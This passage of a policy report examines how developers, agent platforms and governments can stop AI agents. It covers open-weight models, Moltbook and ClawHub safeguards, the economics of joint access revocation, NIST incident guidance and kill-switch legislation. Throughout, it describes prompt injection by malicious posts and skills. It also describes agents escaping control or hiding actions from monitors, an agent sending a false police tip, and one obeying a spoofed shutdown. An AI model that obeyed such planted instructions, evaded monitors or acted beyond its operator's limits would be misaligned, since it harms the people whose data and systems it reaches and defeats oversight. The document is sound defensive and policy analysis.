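An agent framework can use an open model that writes tool calls in a format the framework recognises, as models from the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek families can. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests without added safety text, these models avoided forbidden calls a little less often than GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and far less often than Claude. An operator who switches from Claude to one of these models therefore probably gets a much less careful agent, but one who switches from GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast may not.

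Newer open models are considerably more capable. In August, the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. This was an opinion, but a test that Epoch AI published in October supports it. GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An agent that can do this is dangerous on any network, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM, can't withdraw the copies people already have.

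The most capable open models are too large for most home computers. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes of memory at one byte each and almost 118 at half a byte. An ordinary home computer has 16 or 32 gigabytes. Many people therefore pay a hosting company to run such models. Epoch AI tested some of the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models through two of these companies, Fireworks and Together.

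Many agents on open models run on servers rented from a hosting company, which can stop them by suspending the operator's account even though it didn't develop the model. The operator can then rent a server elsewhere or switch to a smaller model that runs on their own computer. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, needs about 16 gigabytes of memory when each parameter takes up half a byte, so it can run on a good gaming computer.

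### Licences and removal

Epoch AI divides open-weight releases into unrestricted ones and those with limits on use. Gemma 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking have limits, while the later Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 do not. With a restrictive licence, the developer could forbid particular uses, such as running unattended agents on open networks, and demand that a hosting company stop serving customers who break the rule. This works on identifiable companies with assets to lose, but does very little about an anonymous owner with a copy at home. Under an unrestricted licence, these uses may not be a breach at all.

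A developer can also ask repositories, the sites from which people download models, to delete the files. This prevents casual downloads, but anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name, so removal is most useful in the first hours, when few copies exist. Asking hosting companies to stop serving a faulty model is more effective, because large models need their hardware. If the main hosting companies did so, many agents that run on the model would stop on the same day, including those whose owners had not heard of the fault.

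When the fault is unintentional, publishing corrected weights may achieve more than deleting the faulty ones. Hosting companies can replace the old weights for all their customers. Operators who run the model themselves have to download the new version, but most have no reason to prefer a model that obeys malicious posts.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, the developer can watch how agents behave on networks, fix faults and revoke access. If it waits about four months, other companies' open models will on average have caught up, so publishing the weights gives malicious operators little they couldn't already get. But open models lag by four months because of how quickly companies publish weights. If all companies waited longer, the lag would grow and each month of waiting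 would give more protection.

A developer can also publish the weights of a weaker model and keep its best model hosted. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's table, the open model scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI can't recall the published weights, but it could still revoke access to GPT-5.

### Training that resists modification

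Some researchers try to build models whose safeguards survive retraining. In one approach, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour during training, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning works less well. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals can get little dangerous information from it.

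The first approach is hard to evaluate because a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A model that withstands a thousand steps of fine-tuning may fail after ten thousand, or after a thousand with different settings. Even a good result is therefore best treated as an estimate of how much effort an attack takes. Raising that effort can still be worthwhile, because it stops people who would spend only an afternoon on an attack.

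Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works well against risks that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. It helps less with agent networks, because an agent can obey a malicious post if it can follow instructions and use tools, and the developer can't remove those abilities without making the agent useless.

### Whether developers should publish weights

A developer can shut off access to a dangerous hosted model the same day, but it cannot withdraw a model it has openly released. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of the most advanced models keep control over access.

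Operators have a reasonable interest in running models that developers cannot cut off. An operator with its own copy of a model would have kept working through the 18 days without Claude Fable 5, and would have had no reason to fear a notice like the one OpenAI gave Cursor. The Pentagon's fear of losing Claude during an operation was a more dramatic form of the same concern. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting open models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

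Whether a developer should publish a model depends mainly on what it can do that available models can't. Publishing adds little risk if several open models can already do the same things, and it gives operators one more source that nobody can shut off. But if a model is months ahead in cyberattacks, publishing it permanently gives everyone that ability, which is much worse than 18 days without service.

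A large customer can negotiate for a private copy of the model, as the Pentagon did, and get most of the protection that publication would provide. The owner of a single OpenClaw agent can't negotiate for one, but can set up an existing open model as a fallback and accept worse results during an outage.

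## Coordinating with agent platforms and other developers

An agent platform can exclude an agent regardless of which model it runs on, even an open-weight model on its owner's computer. It can also act against an agent without interrupting its other work. Developers can do neither, so a developer that finds a malicious post on a network needs help from the platform, and often from rival developers whose models run the other agents.

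### What a platform can do

The platform can refuse to register an agent. This prevents harm before it starts, but the platform knows almost nothing about a new agent and can't check which tools the agent has. Registration rules therefore mostly limit how many agents one person can create.

Suspending a Moltbook account stops one agent from posting and commenting. But anyone can view the site's public pages, so the agent could still fetch a malicious post and obey it.

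Removing the post protects agents that haven't read it yet. Suppose 30,000 agents each visit every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, and the post is at the top of the feed. 10,000 will have read it after ten minutes, and all of them after half an hour. An altered instruction file such as heartbeat.md would be more dangerous than a post, since agents treat it as a checklist. But it is easier to correct, because agents download the repaired version at their next visit. The platform could add a step telling agents to alert their owners to a malicious skill. Agents on Moltbook ignored mild advice until it became a checklist step, so a general warning would probably do little.

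Resetting every platform key shuts out all agents at once. It is the right measure when the platform can't tell which accounts an attacker controls, but harmless agents also lose access until their owners set up new keys.

A developer that finds a malicious post in its customers' prompts can't see how many agents on other models read it, and the platform hosting the post can't see what an agent did after reading it. The developer could send the platform the post's text without naming any customer. The platform could then delete the post, check its logs for the accounts that fetched it, and warn their owners.

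### Moltbook's checks on its members

Moltbook verifies owners by having them post a claim on X. This gives the platform a person to contact and an account to ban, though a banned owner can open another X account in minutes. In June 2026, three months after Meta bought the site, only about 7 percent of registered agents had a verified owner.

In February 2026, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep people out. Before publishing a post, the site sends a maths puzzle in garbled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person, and allows only a short time for the answer. But a person can still post by writing a script that has a model solve the puzzle. The test also doesn't stop agents from spreading harmful instructions, because a malicious agent can pass it as easily as a harmless one.

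Moltbook's strongest measure was resetting platform keys after the database leak. This made the stolen keys useless, which no developer could have done. But it didn't remove malicious instructions already in agents' memories, so an owner who gave an affected agent a new key let it back onto the network with those instructions intact.

Meta said it bought Moltbook to find "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". That goal gives Meta a commercial reason to keep the site safe, but also to avoid turning away many agents. Meta could also favour agents that run on its own models. Rival developers would find it easier to trust Meta's suspensions if it published the rule behind each one and applied that rule to agents running on any company's models.

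### Removing skills from ClawHub

A malicious post can do more harm if it persuades agents to install a skill. ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, can remove that skill for everyone. In February 2026, OpenClaw began checking ClawHub skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that the scan finds malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones.

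Scanning works best on harmful code. A skill can also consist of written instructions, for example to send the owner's contacts to a certain address, and these may look like an ordinary task. Removing a skill also doesn't delete copies that agents have already installed. OpenClaw's daily update check could reduce this problem if it also downloaded a list of removed skills and the framework disabled any that matched. The publisher can still upload a removed skill again under another name.

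Operators can limit what their agents install, whatever ClawHub does. On May 1, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, joined the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in publishing guidance for organisations that use agents. According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend trusted registries for outside components, lists of approved tools, and records of tool use that people can read. A company can follow this advice, but the owner of a single agent probably won't review every skill.

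### The cost of acting first

If the platform doesn't act, the developers can restrict their models, but the first to do so may lose customers to the others. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem. Competitors may not be as cautious, and if they aren't, the company that restricts its model loses revenue and perhaps its reputation while they profit, at least until a serious incident. Customers who leave during a long interruption may not come back.

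Open models add to the problem. If they will soon have the same dangerous ability, a developer gives up revenue by restricting its own model and gains only a few months of protection. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competition tempts companies to play down risks before release, which leaves more dangers to deal with afterwards. They found evidence that some companies had delayed models for safety tests and that others had rushed them out.

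### When two developers would act together

The hypothetical network of 100,000 agents shows when joint action would last. A's models run 50,000 of the agents, B's run 30,000, and local models run the rest. Suppose each agent earns its developer $1 a month. Each agent still running also costs A and B equal amounts through complaints, investigations and reputational damage.

As before, 60 percent of agents switch models if only one developer revokes access, and 25 percent if both do. If only B does, 14,400 of its agents move to A and 3,600 to local models. The table shows each developer's monthly result in thousands of dollars.

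| Who revokes access | Agents still running | Result if each running agent costs each developer $1 | Result if it costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100,000 | A −50, B −70 | A −150, B −170 |
| A alone | 80,000 | A −80, B −26 | A −160, B −106 |
| B alone | 88,000 | A −24, B −88 | A −112, B −176 |
| Both | 40,000 | A −40, B −40 | A −80, B −80 |

At $1, both developers do better if both revoke access than if neither does. But once both have revoked it, A can improve its result from −40 to −24 by restoring access, and B can improve its own to −26. A promise to keep access revoked would therefore probably fail without a penalty for breaking it.

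At $2, neither developer gains by restoring access once both have revoked it, so joint action is stable. It is harder to start, because a developer that acts alone does slightly worse than if neither had acted. Developer A should still revoke access if it sees at least a 24 percent chance that B will too, and B should if it sees at least a 19 percent chance that A will. A credible warning, with a sign that the other company takes it seriously, could be enough to start joint action.

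In this example, joint action is unstable if each running agent costs each developer less than about $1.35. If the cost is above $2.50, each developer would revoke access even if the other did not. The true costs are unknown and would be hard to estimate during an incident.

A narrower restriction makes cooperation easier because it puts less revenue at risk. Few owners would change models if both developers blocked only the installation of unknown skills. A long incident can also make cooperation easier. If A restores access in the $1 case, it gains about $16,000 in the first month. If B then does the same, A earns $10,000 less in each later month than it would under joint action, so A is worse off overall by the end of the third month.

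O'Brien and colleagues suggest two ways to change the incentives. Governments could make a company liable if it fails to withdraw a dangerous model promptly, or developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs. In the $1 case, a pool that paid A $17,000 and B $15,000 for each month they kept the restriction would remove the gain from breaking it. The pool would need rules against free riders, such as companies that join only when they expect to claim.

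### Channels for sharing warnings

Developers can warn one another without agreeing on a response. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meta, which owns Moltbook, is also a member, so a warning through the Forum could reach it. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers use the Forum to work out how the industry should respond to a dangerous model already in use.

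O'Brien and colleagues also point to two arrangements from cybersecurity. In an information sharing and analysis centre, such as the one for banks, each member reports the attackers it has seen and receives the other members' reports. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately, so they can fix it before the public learns of it. Software makers mostly use such disclosure to help their own customers. But AI developers would have to discuss defences with competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues think regulation may be needed to make them do so.

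Direct contact can also work, as it did when OpenCode warned developers about its users' leaked keys. That case was easy because each company could check its own keys and nobody had to decide whether an agent's behaviour was harmful.

Developers can't warn others about harm they haven't discovered. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several long delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on July 18, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. In 84 days, an agent that visits Moltbook every 30 minutes would make more than 4,000 visits.

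### Limits on what developers can share

Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between competitors on prices, output and which customers to serve. Developers take little legal risk when they share a description of a malicious post, but agreeing to cut off the same reseller is much riskier because it could look like a boycott. After the emergency shutdown in O'Brien and colleagues' third scenario, the company presses its rivals to agree to limits on any model trained with more than 70 percent of the computation used for the faulty model. Existing models would have no internet access, and new ones would not be released, until someone had designed a suitable safety test. A competition authority would probably want to examine such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. Developers can reduce the risk by sharing the evidence and then deciding separately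 what to do.

The prompts that reveal an attack may contain confidential customer information, such as email or contracts. The malicious post is usually public, so developers can share its text, the name of the skill it promotes and the web address that receives stolen data. These details also help more than customers' names, since an attacker may use a different account with each company.

**Standards of evidence.** One developer may act on a suspicious pattern of requests, while another may require evidence of a harmful tool call. If the hypothetical developer with a million accounts shared every account its first detector had flagged, about half the entries would be wrong, and a rival that suspended matching customers would repeat those errors. The sender of a warning should therefore state what it saw and how sure it is. The scoring system that Anthropic and other companies proposed after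 the Fable 5 dispute could help them compare how severe attacks are, but they would still need to agree on how much proof each response requires.

### The October 2026 guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives detailed advice on incidents in which agents escape their developers' control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on October 16. The title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

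The guidance is voluntary and contains ten practices in five stages, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes one by one.

| Stage | Practice | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give each agent only the access it needs; limit messages between agents to intended channels |
| Prepare | 2. Organisation and staff | Run drills; score the severity of incidents; give outsiders a way to report them |
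| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the agent framework, the computer and the network; set traps that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from logs; test whether an attack can defeat the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep logs, model weights and rejected tool calls; have people verify the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke any credentials they reached |
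| Recover | 7. Checks before a restart | Rebuild from a clean version; replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised; share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish information where appropriate |

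Several of these practices would be useful on an agent network. If one agent has obeyed a malicious post, other agents on the same model may obey it too, so a developer has good reason to pause similar agents. A developer could also replay the post to a corrected model before restoring access. The advice on evidence is harder to follow with customers' agents, because keeping full logs may conflict with no-retention contracts. National Law Review advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident.

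### Whom the guidance addresses

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the target more narrowly as unreleased agents, particularly those with reduced safeguards, and other high-risk systems closed to the public. The Hugging Face attack fits CISA's description, but an ordinary OpenClaw agent on Moltbook doesn't.

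The definition of an incident also excludes the main danger on agent networks. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. If an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. The definition therefore excludes an agent that obeys a malicious post on Moltbook, though it may cover one that opens extra accounts on its own initiative. If an agent goes wrong without any attacker and its posts mislead other agents, its own actions are uninstructed, but it is unclear whether it counts as an "adversarial source" of the other agents' instructions.

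TechRadar's article criticises this exclusion and adds that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits the accounts, login tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has a commercial interest in this point, but the point is fair for agents that work through their owners' email and payment accounts. The article also complains that the guidance neglects outside victims. About half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The complaint is only partly right, because although the victims are not among the document's intended readers, under Practice 8 developers should notify them and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams.

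The October guidance gives developers a detailed starting point, but they still have to decide how to apply it to customers' agents. Operators have the separate guidance from May. The October document has no instructions specifically for platforms, so it doesn't cover how quickly Moltbook should remove a malicious post or whom it should warn.

Further work by NIST may fill some of these gaps. It held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants and published the report on November 2. Participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that uses many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also asked for common reporting formats. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST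 also plans a community where organisations can exchange lessons and run practice exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and agent platforms would be useful members.

### The case for local control

Some security specialists doubt that any shared mechanism could stop agents across so many companies. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, said in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. He advises organisations to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. A shared switch would also require agreement on who may use it, and a mistake could interrupt services that people depend on.

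The other specialists in IT Brew's article recommend measures that an operator can take alone. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests listing all agents and dividing them into small groups, each with permissions that the operator can revoke. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that an agent can't run forever. This advice is sound because an operator knows what its agent is supposed to do and can stop one task without affecting anyone else, although all three specialists work for companies that sell security products or services. ASD's ACSC, the Australian cybersecurity agency that helped write the May guidance, similarly tells organisations to plan for failures and monitor their own agents.

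Many operators don't keep track of all the agents in their systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that TechInformed cites, 82 percent of companies had found AI agents they hadn't known about. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, benefits from such results, but the finding is plausible because employees can install agents themselves.

Even a careful operator can't see a pattern across the network. Suppose a malicious post causes 1,000 of the hypothetical network's 100,000 agents to each upload a private file. An owner with one affected agent sees only one upload and may think it was a mistake. If the affected agents are spread evenly across the network, developer A can find about 500 similar uploads in its traffic and trace them to the same post.

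Cybersecurity agencies pool reports for the same reason. In November 2026, CISA revised its incident form to help analysts notice attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). A rule that would make some reports compulsory was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

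Rebholz's objection applies to a shared switch but much less to a shared warning. Developer A could send the post's address and the skill's name to Moltbook, ClawHub and developer B. Moltbook could then delete the post, ClawHub could remove the skill, and B could block requests to install it. Owners of agents on local models would still have to delete the skill themselves, so the warning also needs to reach them.

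## Laws that allow or require a developer to stop a model

A developer that chooses to suspend a customer or withdraw a model relies on its contracts. Public law can also require developers to be able to stop their models, give a government the power to order a stop, and determine who bears the loss when thousands of agents stop working.

The US government used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because it had no law made for the purpose. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis, and that no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

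### The European Union's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can first demand documents, test the model and discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This procedure suits a lasting fault in a model much better than a malicious post that spreads within hours.

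The Act defines withdrawal as keeping an AI system from reaching the market, and recall as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Both definitions refer to AI systems, such as finished products built on a model, so the Commission would have to adapt them to apply to the model itself.

For a hosted model, a recall would probably mean that the developer and its cloud hosts stop answering requests from customers in the EU. Every agent there that runs on the model would stop or switch to another model, whether or not it had caused harm. If the developer couldn't tell its EU customers from the rest, it might shut the model off everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Copies on people's own computers would keep running. The Commission therefore has good reason to ask first for a narrower measure, such as a classifier that blocks one kind of tool call.

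### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, an operator must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks a lamp shop's job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that answers the shop's email probably isn't.

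Perez objects that the Act doesn't settle who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. This is a fair criticism of the rules for operators, since Article 14 doesn't specify which employee may press the stop button. It applies less to public authorities, because Article 79 lets national regulators require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days.

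### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. It has not become law, and PolicyRisk's page on the bill lists it as in committee.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, including slowing the service, disabling capabilities and returning to an earlier version. The bill borrows the term "deployment corrections" from O'Brien and colleagues.

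A company would have to meet three conditions to come under the bill:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, or a product that contains one.
- It offers this system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

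A large cloud host could meet all three, so the government could order it to stop a model that another company developed. The developer of a free open-weight model might meet neither of the last two. Lieu's argument for the bill in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) concerned "closed-weight models".

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a model stopped after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

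The last definition is very broad. If one OpenClaw agent obeyed a malicious post on Moltbook and installed a harmful skill, it would arguably be pursuing a goal its owner never intended. NIST's voluntary guidance of October 2026 excludes such cases. The bill guards against overreaction mainly by requiring orders to be proportionate, so a single misled agent might justify suspending one account but not withdrawing the model.

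The definition may also not cover the kind of incident that Lieu cited in August to show the bill's urgency. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) or other structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, but the government could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

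After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, so a wrongly stopped model could remain unavailable for a week before the company got its first answer. The bill would give operators no right of appeal.

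A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A very large developer might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to stop its main product. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

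### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy tried to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul blocked him, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

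Two House proposals from the summer and autumn take other approaches. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two representatives announced on September 9, would have NIST write guidelines for organisations on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. For an agent network, those guidelines might be more useful than a shutdown switch, since someone has to find the agents before stopping them.

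Senators were also negotiating a broader law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a possible duty of care, under which developers would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions. The government could seek to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Part of the proposal would stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws, which could block California's plans. President Trump said existing powers were adequate. The accord that he and six technology companies signed on September 29 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

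### California from SB 1047 to an emergency order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as ending the training of a model and the operation of all copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". This excluded copies on a customer's own server or a hobbyist's computer. The exclusion made the requirement possible to meet, but a developer could have complied while thousands of agents kept running on downloaded weights.

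Newsom returned to the idea two years later. On September 18, 2026, he signed an executive order directing officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff and recommend changes to state law by November 16. The order did not itself require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that California be able to order the immediate shutdown of an AI model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.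 The state's emergency services office would then investigate each case.

California's proposal would let officials act before any harm occurs, whereas the federal AI Kill Switch Act would let them act only after an incident. Acting earlier could prevent much more damage, but the evidence is usually weaker then, so mistaken orders are more likely. California's proposal handles this risk better because it requires officials to use the least restrictive measure and requires the order to end.

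Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the developer would still act first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. Companies would prepare containment plans with their cloud hosts, including ways to disable autonomous agents, and independent specialists would test these plans regularly. But the report acknowledges that models already running on other people's servers are hard to disable, a gap that SB 1047 also had.

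The recommendations are not binding, so for now California has no power to order such a shutdown. Legislators can propose bills when they return on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### China's rules on humanlike agents

China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the rules approached. The companies could act on a whole category of agents because they run both the models and the service where users create the agents. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do the same to OpenClaw agents.

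A known date also gives companies time to warn users, which Anthropic didn't have in June. But complying by removing a whole category of agents, which is cheaper than checking each one, means that owners of harmless agents lose them too.

### Stopping as a legal duty

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that legislators think too much about the switch itself, and that a working stop also requires someone with the authority to use it, a rule about what evidence is enough, and a decision about whose knowledge counts. Perez illustrates this with an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, his clothing caught in the steps, and he died ten days later. Passengers walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, though the stop button was marked and anyone could press it.

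Laws for older industries differ on who can order a shutdown. A chemical plant can explode if someone cuts the power, so American law leaves emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court, but the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government more power than either law, since orders under it would need no court approval and would have no expiry date.

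AI agents are harder to stop than a refinery because no single party controls the whole system and an agent may work around a stop command. Perez also describes an agent that obeyed too readily. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A law that requires agents to obey stop commands should therefore also require a way to check who sent them.

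To see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had language models from two rival companies classify about 1,400 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system in cases involving physical harm or agents. The percentages are rough because the sample contains only reported incidents and was classified by models rather than people.

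Perez also surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep or when the system may run again.

To reduce the risk, the proposed reform would require every company that controls a point where someone could halt an agent to keep a working way to do so. It would let the government order cloud hosts and other infrastructure companies to stop an agent in an emergency, and it would give regulators and independent evaluators a right to the evidence. In case a stop fails, it would also require backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage.

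This describes the gaps in the current bills well, especially on evidence and restarting. But Perez's incident data weaken the claim that stopping is mainly a legal problem. If the technical means to stop agents are mostly missing, a simple duty to build them might help more at first than a careful division of authority.

### Revoking an agent's legal authority

Stopping a model doesn't settle whether the agent's earlier acts still bind its owner. When the lamp shop's agent reserved 200 lamps, for instance, the supplier may have relied on the order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would also address this. Existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly authorized it.

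Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would link each agent to at least one person or company. Contracts written partly as software would check each of the agent's actions as it happens, using the law then in force. Revocation, which they call a "legal kill switch", would end the agent's authority.

The record of each check could settle disputes about earlier acts. If the agent reserved the lamps at 2 p.m. within its authority and the owner revoked that authority at 3 p.m., the reservation would stand unless the contract allowed the shop to cancel it. An order placed at 3:05 p.m. would be unauthorized. The result is often less certain under ordinary agency law, because a business that ends a human agent's authority can still be bound by the agent's later deals with people who reasonably believed the authority continued.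 A registry that the supplier must check before accepting an order would make that belief much harder to justify.

The contracts' main weakness is that they bind only those who have agreed to them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and leave its legal basis and practical testing as open questions. They would like organisations to admit only registered agents. This would give owners a strong reason to register, but it would also exclude hobbyists, as would a platform rule requiring tokens from a model's developer.

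### An agent in several countries

Suppose an operator in Brazil runs an agent on an American developer's model, which a cloud host serves from Germany. The operator also keeps an open-weight model on its own computer as a fallback. The agent has followed instructions in a malicious post and is copying files from a French client's server. The client had given the agent a login.

| Part | Under Perez's proposal | Under AULA |
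|---|---|---|
| American developer | Must be able to stop its model; its government can order it to | Has a power to revoke only if the contract gives it one |
| Cloud host in Germany | Must be able to suspend the account; authorities there can order it to | Can refuse the agent if it checks the registry |
| Open-weight model in Brazil | Only an order from Brazil reaches the operator directly | Keeps running, but the agent has no authority to act |
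| French client's server | Needs backup measures to contain the damage | Can refuse the agent automatically |

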